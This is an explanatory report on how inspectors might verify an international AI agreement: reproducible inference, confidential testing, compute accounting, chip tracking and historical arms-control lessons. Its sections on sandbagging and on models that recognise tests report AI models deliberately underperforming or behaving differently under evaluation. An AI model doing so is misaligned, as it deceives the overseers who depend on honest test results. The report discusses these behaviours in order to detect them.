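Re-runs don't always match the original results, even when the host is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and small differences can grow over many training steps. Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but a host could use that tolerance to hide small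 changes.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examines two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. It finds that an inspector with the right records can reproduce their outputs bit for bit, provided the software avoids operations whose order can vary between runs. The host doesn't have to slow its model down. The inspector doesn't need identical hardware either, because Cankaya showed that software can imitate the rounding of several kinds of Nvidia chip. The rounding errors are then useful evidence of which hardware and software the host used.

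With this method, inspectors could pick past answers at random and confirm that the model in everyday use is the one they tested. Training is harder to reproduce because thousands of chips exchange results for months. To use the method in a data centre that runs on Huawei's chips, inspectors would also need a way to imitate those chips.

### Running secret tests on secret weights

The second task, verifying test results, requires a place where the host's model can be run on the inspectors' tasks without revealing the weights to the inspectors or the tasks to the host. Simply watching the test would not help much. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

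One such tool is confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips. Baker and colleagues describe how it is meant to work:

1. Both sides examine the program that will run the tests.
2. The host supplies its weights and the inspectors supply their tasks, all encrypted so that only the approved program on a particular chip can use them.
3. The chip runs the program and prevents anyone from reading the data inside.
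4. The chip signs the result digitally, which confirms that it came from the approved program.

The signature and the fingerprint together prove that the declared weights produced this result on these tasks. The host can't see the tasks, so it relies on the program to stop the inspectors from using them to extract the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

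A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contain 8 × 10¹² bits, so even thousands of results would reveal almost nothing about them. But the results could reveal more about the model's capability than the host intended. Seven pass-or-fail tests with well-chosen pass marks can locate a score between 0 and 100 to within one point, because seven results have 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations. An agreement would therefore have to fix the pass marks and the number of tests in advance.

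The hardest part is that both sides also have to trust the chip. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, but China and the United States each have reason to suspect the other's chips. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break into the current versions. The Oxford initiative considers the technology usable today for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but thinks the most sensitive work would need serious investment in data-centre security.

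### A data centre both sides trust

The two states could secure a whole building instead of relying on one chip's security features. Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, propose installing simple verification devices in each side's AI data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate site, which could be in a neutral country, would run the sensitive calculations, such as repeating samples of training or testing a model. It could receive a lot of information but would release only a short, agreed answer.

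Both states would still need to be confident that the site's hardware contains nothing hidden. Cankaya's system overview describes this as an unsolved problem for advanced chips and proposes that each state trust only chips made in its own country. Each side would supply its own computers for repeating the work, and the two would compare results. The computers would stay in a secure area at the host's facility, and no confidential data would leave, even in encrypted form. Devices on the network cables would fingerprint the data passing through, and the host would store the data until the inspectors asked for a random part of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such devices on every data cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world.

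Cankaya's design is easier for a suspicious government to accept in one respect, because the government's weights stay at home. But it also brings a rival's equipment close to those weights. A malicious device might leak information through its permitted cable or by radio or sound, and a foreign intelligence service might corrupt an inspector or a guard. The design relies on physical separation, sensors, guards from different backgrounds and random equipment checks to prevent this.

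He argues that a check doesn't have to catch every violation, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation at each of ten independent inspections, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But a state could practise on a copy of the equipment and then attempt only the methods that worked, so the real chance might be much lower.

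The two sides' computers may also produce different results when nobody has cheated, because of a hardware fault or an error in the testing software. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat can go undetected if they excuse mismatches as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to find the common false alarms before they install the system, and to agree on what the host must disclose when a mismatch occurs. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips or partial penalties.

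### Prototypes in late 2026

Engineers have built several parts of this inspection, but no two rival governments have carried out the whole of it. UK AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a pilot that used confidential computing to run AI safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. The participants were on good terms, so the pilot is weak evidence that the method would withstand an attack by a hostile state.

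Cankaya's exact reproduction of model outputs is the most encouraging result on accuracy, although it covers inference and not training. His system overview also sets a cost target for a future verification system, which in total should add less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to the price of the hardware it monitors.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need to trust hardware, because they let a host prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. Their main drawback is speed. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving a single run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model took 803 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 proofs in a row would take 93 days, and frontier models are far larger. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a second option in case they improve.

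Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to evade technical verification methods until research makes substantial progress. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

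### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Even a secure and accurate test can't measure the most a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the inspectors know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed with those tools, those instructions and that budget. Let s(e) be the model's expected score on a test under a particular form of elicitation, e. Its capability on that test is the highest expected score that any available elicitation can produce:

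capability = maximum of s(e) over all e

Inspectors can try only a few ways of eliciting a model's capabilities, so even the best of these may have an expected score below the model's maximum. Luck or leaked tasks can inflate a measured score, but repeating the test and keeping the tasks secret reduce those errors. If an agreement caps scores at 50 per cent, a reliable result of 60 per cent shows a violation, but a result of 40 per cent doesn't show compliance, because a method the inspectors didn't try might score above the cap.

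Testers can raise this lower bound if the host gives them enough to work with.

| What testers need | How it helps | Difficulty in a confidential inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | They can remove safeguards and adapt the model | The host fears theft |
| Further training | They can find abilities that a little practice would bring out | The secure site needs enough chips to train the model as well as run it |
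| Tools | The model can write and run programs or search for information | The host's best tools may be as secret as the model |
| A large budget | The model can make more attempts and work on each for longer | The inspectors may have far fewer chips than the host |
| Time | They can learn from failures and improve the set-up | The host wants to start using the model |

Good elicitation is difficult when testers can see only a pass-or-fail result. They usually improve a set-up by reading records of what the model did and working out why it failed, but those records could reveal the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that people or AI agents might be able to run repeated tests inside the secure system, but note that human testers make confidentiality harder to protect. An AI agent could read the failures, change the instructions and try again, with only the final result leaving the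 site. Both sides would have to examine the agent beforehand, since a poor one would produce too low a score.

Inspectors could also set the pass mark below the cap. If stronger elicitation raised scores by up to 15 points in past experiments, a model subject to a 50 per cent cap would have to score below 35. The margin would need to come from experiments on similar models, because the effect varies.

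A host can also make a model deliberately underperform in tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment. The training record gives inspectors some protection, because they can look for training with no obvious purpose other than lowering test scores, and compare the model's score with what other developers achieved with similar compute. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train but performs like one that took 10²⁵ deserves a closer look, although the developer may simply have done a poor job.

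### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during the test than in ordinary use. In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that Chinese models were becoming much better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a rise from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The laboratory used a test, originally from Anthropic, that puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation.

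The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores for what researchers call evaluation awareness. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 per cent. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, though the model did identify the situation as fictional in its written reasoning.

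The Next Web interprets Kimi's 60 per cent as the share of cases in which the model recognised the test and changed its responses. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk on the findings, describes it only as the share in which the model showed awareness of being tested. The second reading is safer, because a model can recognise a test without underperforming. The experiment examined bad behaviour, not ability, so it doesn't show that any of these models hid a skill. But a model that underperforms only in tests needs some way to recognise them, and Neo Research's results suggest that Chinese and American models increasingly can.

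Inspectors could make their tasks look more like the model's ordinary work. Anthropic is trying to make its own tests more realistic, but admits that its ways of measuring how often models recognise tests are imperfect and that models may do so more often than researchers can detect. Inspectors who can reproduce samples of a model's past work could also compare its performance on them with its test results. If it regularly solves harder problems at work than in the tests, the test scores probably understate its capabilities.

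China's latest AI safety framework lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities as risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. But inspectors would have few earlier published results for comparison. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, though the companies may have done other tests in private.

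### Classified military models

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked very similar. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts from either side could check such a measurement against an agreed standard.

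Military software is harder to check than missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that inspectors have nothing to weigh or count, and that a civilian model and a military one can look the same. A state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have another copy, whereas destroying a missile leaves it with one fewer. A short period of extra training can also give a permitted model a forbidden ability without any outward sign. A model may also behave differently in a test, while a missile emits the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them.

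A state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors handle its classified models, but it might let its own security-cleared staff test them on sealed equipment. The two governments would first agree on a narrow question, such as whether the model can complete any of 50 simulated attacks on a power grid within a fixed budget. The inspectors would deliver several identical computers containing encrypted tasks. The host state would choose one at random to take apart and use another for the test, in a room with no outside connections. Its staff would load the model, and the computer would check the model's fingerprint against the declaration, run the tasks and display only "yes" or "no". The host would keep the computer afterwards, so that no secrets could leave inside it.

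This would prove that the declared file gave that answer in that set-up. The inspectors would have to trust that the seals held and that the file was the model the military uses. The staff could load a weaker civilian version, and the military would be very unlikely to let inspectors compare the test with its operational records. The staff would also have little reason to draw out the model's best performance, so the inspectors would have to build strong elicitation into the computer beforehand.

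Even the single yes-or-no answer could be too sensitive, because a rival could use it to judge how much it had to fear and whether to strengthen its power grid. Governments might accept such questions only about abilities both had agreed to give up, since each would then expect to answer "no".

Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of work. They are most pessimistic about mobile devices such as weapons. Their plan for data centres already assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so inspecting a model that runs only in a military data centre is more realistic than inspecting one inside a drone.

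Help Net Security suggests starting by tracking how much compute each country uses for military AI, because compute use leaves measurable traces. Such figures could put an upper limit on estimates of what a state trains from scratch in its military data centres, but adapting a civilian model would barely show up in them.

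## Finding training and computing that a state has not declared

A state could let inspectors test every model it declares and still train another in secret. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors must show that known data centres were not used for undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

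A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were less likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of spotting an unreported training run in a known data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, their overall chance of catching the state would be 20 per cent, and better monitoring of known sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues add that a state might also combine small violations of both kinds.

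### Accounting for known data centres

Baker and colleagues would check known sites through compute accounting, which resembles an audit. Inspectors work out how much computing a site could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and see whether the rest is enough for a forbidden training run:

unexplained compute = chips × operations per second × time − verified work

A low cap on the computing used in a training run requires much more precise accounting than a high one. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year it can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that total. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, the site could not exceed it within a year.

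Inspectors can count the chips in person and use cameras to check that none come or go. They can verify the work by re-running random samples, as they would to check a declared model's training. Power meters show when the chips are busy and, to some extent, what they are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test for signs of training that inspectors can consult at any time without raising its rate of false alarms. The test catches most disguised training runs within a day. The strongest disguise the researchers found still escapes detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needs 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A government might use that much extra compute to hide a model, though few companies would.

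Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that re-running the declared work greatly tightens that limit.

Inspectors can also compare a site's building with its declared plans, because an extra power line or network cable could serve unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues want to scan the chips and compare their layout with the maker's design, though nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a design that makes large training runs impractical. Chips would be split into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that could carry text but would be too slow for the constant exchanges that training requires. Inspectors could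 check the links without reading any code.

A military site would be harder to check, because a state can cite national security to keep inspectors away from the machines. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. If the remaining checks were too weak, the state would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect known sites to remain manageable because a shutdown works even when every subtler method fails.

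### How small a cluster the draft agreement covers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. They set the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own so many chips and because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. States would have to register any larger cluster, which could break the cap much sooner:

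| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned registration | MIRI's view of how hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Close to quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

MIRI's times are about 40 per cent of those the earlier H100 assumptions would give, because MIRI assumes that developers use a faster number format and keep the chips busier.

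The draft's main text gives states 120 days to register all their clusters, but its detailed schedule allows two years for the smallest. Even the schedule's faster deadlines leave little margin, because a hidden cluster of 100 H100s that started training on the first day would reach 85 per cent of the cap by day 100.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute required to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After t years, the cluster size that matters is therefore:

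size = original size / 3ᵗ

If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, it would take about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. MIRI rates satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000, only somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. Satellites could probably find such a programme today but might miss it in three or four years. Scher and Thiergart add that the amount of computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together, the two trends mean that a programme able to get the latest chips would need about a fifth as much electricity after one year.

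Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, a gain that would ordinarily take almost two years. A similar jump could undermine monitoring with little warning, which is another reason for the draft's limits on research.

Undeclared training is harder to find when a state spreads one training run over several sites, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centres. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. They think a government could easily afford this even if splitting the work raised its cost by 30 per cent. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, though it had no need to hide the connections between them.

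Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. But finding a single site with 5,000 chips might not show that it was part of something larger.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but expect chips to be the more reliable target. They doubt that inspectors could find every data centre that matters, because a state that had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Chips are also closer to what an AI agreement regulates. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for large data centres would send inspectors to many irrelevant sites, some of them running sensitive government networks.

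They also argue that a government can hide a building more easily than it can secretly reproduce the industry behind advanced AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors in these chips, three companies make most of the fast memory, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. MIRI's *Summary* of the work (2026) repeats the preference for chips.

Epoch AI's research, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, offers some support. Epoch traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78 per cent), but the data centres it located held only 15 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Epoch looked only for the largest and most visible sites.

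#### Registers and sales records

Under MIRI's draft, each state would give the agreement's technical body a register listing the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, so a state could not report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

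Inspectors could then compare the register with sales, customs and factory records:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − registered

Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes got their chips through traceable channels at some point. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest watching for sudden rises in chip imports and large payments to chipmakers. Banks already report suspicious transactions to governments, and American officials check what foreign buyers do with exported weapons.

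Small errors in these records matter because countries have so many chips. If China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, an error of 1 per cent is 18,000 H100-equivalents. On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ operations in 16 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. This puts a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total, so monitoring most of the world's chips would not be enough.

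A company has to buy its chips from a seller that keeps records, but a state may own the factory and run the customs service, and it can set chips aside before an agreement begins. Supply records are therefore weakest for chips made domestically and for chips that changed hands years ago. They should be much better for new chips if inspectors track each one from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a complete system of this kind would leave inspectors with only the older chips to find.

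New chips could also help confirm their location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the servers would time the replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method needs chips with better protection against tampering, since someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

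### Satellites, electricity and inspections

The most useful sign of a data centre in satellite images is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires rows of cooling towers or large water chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a shipping container.

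In a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, his image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that level. This was one small study using public images, and intelligence agencies presumably do better.

Electricity records show how much power a site draws and whether it does so day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts of power. A foreign government would also have to get the data from the local electricity company or through espionage.

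A commercial data centre leaves public traces through its customers, permits and grid connection. A state can avoid these by doing without customers, classifying the permits and building its own power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be hard to hide.

Satellites and electricity records can only show inspectors where to look. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting factories with very high power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they really are factories. An inspector inside a building can see immediately whether it is a data centre. But a government, unlike a company that the law requires to admit inspectors, can delay a visit or refuse it on grounds of military secrecy. Inspectors also see a site only as it is on the day they arrive.

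### Staff and intelligence services

A secret programme needs researchers, engineers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Suppose it employs 500 people and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. For a programme with 50 people, the chance would be 5 per cent.

Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe how American regulators pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with staff, because a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own initiative.

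A state can imprison staff who talk, not just dismiss them as a company can. It can also choose staff for their loyalty, watch them closely and tell each of them very little. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Changes in what researchers publish and where they work can point to a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to notice if many of them changed jobs at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways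 to check limits on AI research, with a separate group for uncovering secret projects.

Intelligence services can combine all these clues with intercepted messages and information from spies. Scher and colleagues want governments to start this work before an agreement takes effect, so that each can check the other's declarations against its own picture of the other's data centres. A state can afford far better counter-intelligence than a company can. Analysts may also misread what they collect if they expect a secret programme to look like the ones they already know.

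### What a year of silence shows

Suppose chip records and remote sensing each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme in a given year, while insiders and intelligence services each have a 20 per cent chance. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the four channels work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.69

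Together they would catch the programme 69 per cent of the time, although no single channel does better than 30.

If the four channels find nothing for a year, that is fairly good evidence that no programme exists. A government that believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has one would expect a programme in about 200 of 1,000 such cases, and the channels would miss 63 of those. In the other 800 there is nothing to find. After a year with no detection, the chance that a programme exists is therefore 63 / (63 + 800), or about 7 per cent. For a government that started at 50 per cent, it would be 24 per cent. The starting estimate matters because Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

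The calculation depends heavily on the channels being independent, but in practice one decision can weaken several at once. Keeping a programme small, for example, makes it harder to see from space and leaves fewer employees who might talk. The table starts from a belief of 20 per cent and compares the results for independent channels with those under two kinds of shared failure.

| Assumption | Chance of detection in a year | Belief after 1 silent year | Belief after 5 silent years |
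|---|---|---|---|
| The channels are independent | 69% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| Weaker channels find only what the strongest would find anyway | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| A third of programmes are immune to all four channels | 46% | 12% | 8% |

In the last case, the estimated probability of an undeclared programme never falls much below 8 per cent, however long the channels find nothing. They soon find the careless programmes, so any that remain are ones they cannot find. A fifth channel with the same weakness would hardly help, but one that works differently would help much more, even if its yearly chance of success was low.

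### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work the treaty banned. From 1973 much of it took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The convention had no inspectors, so other governments had to rely on intelligence.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The outbreak was a strong clue that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised it publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not visit, so they lacked the evidence to settle the argument.

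Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. He described an effort much larger than Western governments had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

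The programme therefore ran for about 16 years before other governments had firm evidence of its scale. If four independent channels had given a combined 69 per cent chance of exposing it each year, the odds against it staying hidden that long would have been about 100 million to one. Either the real chances were far lower or the channels failed together, and probably both, since the state controlled travel, the press and scientific contact with foreigners.

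The example of a 500-person AI programme also looks optimistic. If the Soviet programme employed 20,000 people on average, a cautious figure, its staff worked about 320,000 person-years before Pasechnik left. That suggests the yearly chance of any one person revealing the secret was closer to 1 in 300,000 than 1 in 1,000. But many of the staff knew only a small part of the secret, and Soviet scientists could seldom travel. AI researchers today have much more contact with foreign colleagues.

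Biological weapons are also much easier to hide than a cluster of 100,000 chips. The tanks that grow anthrax can look like those that produce vaccines, and they don't need megawatts of electricity. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed to a few hundred, the Soviet biological weapons programme would become a closer comparison.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme for most of the 1980s, even though it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. Under their agreement, the inspectors' job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, not to search for what it had left out. While they did this, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site.

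Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It relied largely on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned because it was inefficient and used huge amounts of power. Foreign analysts were looking for more modern methods, and Iraq could make much of the equipment itself. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20.

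After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its weapons of mass destruction and to accept inspections wherever inspectors chose to go. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the enrichment work. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in September they found documents describing the design of a bomb. The inspectors relied on both intelligence and the defector to know where to go, and they had access because Iraq had lost the war.

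The IAEA then changed its system to look for undeclared work as well as verify declarations. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A country that signs it must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of important equipment and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

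Much of nuclear inspection practice would transfer to AI. States could declare their data centres, chip factories, chip imports and purchases of cooling equipment, and inspectors could enter every building on a declared site. Inspectors looking for hidden clusters would also have to consider methods that a company would reject as wasteful, such as using large numbers of older chips. But computing leaves no residue comparable to the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors can detect. If a state removed the chips before inspectors arrived, an empty room with a large power supply would be suspicious but wouldn't show what had been trained there.

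MIRI's draft would let states request challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places they suspect. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years. A government may hesitate to request one if a mistaken accusation would embarrass it, or if it would have to reveal a source to justify the request.

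## Setting limits when the other side's capability is uncertain

A government that leads in AI can safely accept a limit only if it would have time to react when a rival broke it. It has to allow for progress the rival has already hidden, as well as for the delay before anyone notices a violation:

measured lead − possible undisclosed capability > time to detect + time to respond

All four terms are in months. The measured lead is the gap between the two countries' best known models. The time to respond is how long the leader would need to act once it found out that the rival had carried on, for example by restarting its own large training runs. If the leader stops at the limit and the rival secretly continues at the frontier's usual pace, the gap closes by a month every month. The left-hand side is therefore the time the leader has before the rival catches up.

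CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro puts the measured US lead at 8 months. Suppose China might have 4 months of undisclosed capability, and the United States would need 3 months to detect a violation and 2 to respond. The true lead could then be only 8 − 4 = 4 months, while detection and response would take 3 + 2 = 5, so the condition fails. China could draw level a month before the United States had responded. If better monitoring cut detection to 1 month, detection and response would take 3 months in total, and the condition would hold with a month to spare.

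Monitoring takes longer to find some cheats than others, so a detection time means little without a probability. The four search channels in the earlier example had a 69 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme in a year. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent a month, or 25 per cent over three months, and the channels would need about two years to reach 90 per cent. To reach 90 per cent within three months, they would need a 54 per cent chance of exposing the programme each month.

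The leader has more time if it slows down without stopping, or if the rival can't keep up its usual pace alone. With the frontier's usual pace as 1, the time until the rival draws level is:

(measured lead − possible undisclosed capability) / (rival's pace − leader's pace)

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Months until a 4-month margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
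| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

A leader that needs 5 months to detect and respond would be too late in the first case but not in the others.

The follower has a similar problem. China can see that it trails released American models by about 8 months, but it can't see the unreleased ones. If those are 3 months better, the true lag is 11 months. If China then stopped at an agreed limit while the United States secretly carried on, the lag would reach 16 months before China had detected the violation and responded. A government in China's position would want:

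measured lag + leader's possible undisclosed capability + time to detect + time to respond < largest gap it can tolerate

If China could tolerate a gap of 15 months, this agreement would fail, but it would pass if detection took only 1 month.

Washington would be planning for a capability gap as small as 4 months and Beijing for one as large as 11. They can't both be right, yet each government has a sensible reason to refuse limits. Tests of unreleased models could help both by narrowing the range, although evidence of a very large gap might alarm Beijing more than the uncertainty did.

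### Limits on inputs and on capability

Hidden models are a bigger problem for a cap on capability than for a cap on training compute, because a secret model doesn't make chips or new training runs harder to find. But under a compute cap, a state could keep using a strong model it had trained before the agreement, unless the agreement also covered existing models.

The main uncertainty under a compute cap is how much a rival can do with the permitted compute. Negotiators can allow for this with a safety margin:

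cap = danger level / (s × 3ᵗ)

The danger level is the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model with known methods. The factor s is how many times more efficient the rival's secret methods might be, and t is the number of years until the next revision. The 3 is the yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues assume.

Suppose the danger level is 10²⁶ operations and s is 2. If the parties revise the cap every six months, they can set it at 2.9 × 10²⁵. If they revise it every three years, they have to start at 1.9 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much. Frequent revision therefore leaves more room for harmless work. If s were 7, roughly the gain from the transformer, the six-monthly cap would have to be 8 × 10²⁴.

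Each revision also gives one side a chance to stall. A state that has found better methods gains from every month the old cap stays in place. The parties could avoid this by lowering the cap on a fixed schedule unless both governments vote to hold it.

A capability cap needs no such schedule, because an ability to attack power grids is just as dangerous however little compute it took to develop. But inspectors would still have to replace leaked tasks and improve their elicitation. The two limits could work together. If a declared model complied with the compute cap but did much better than expected on the capability tests, that would be a reason to lower the compute cap early.

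In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a weaker bargain in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Either country could still go ahead with the run, but detection would take less time.

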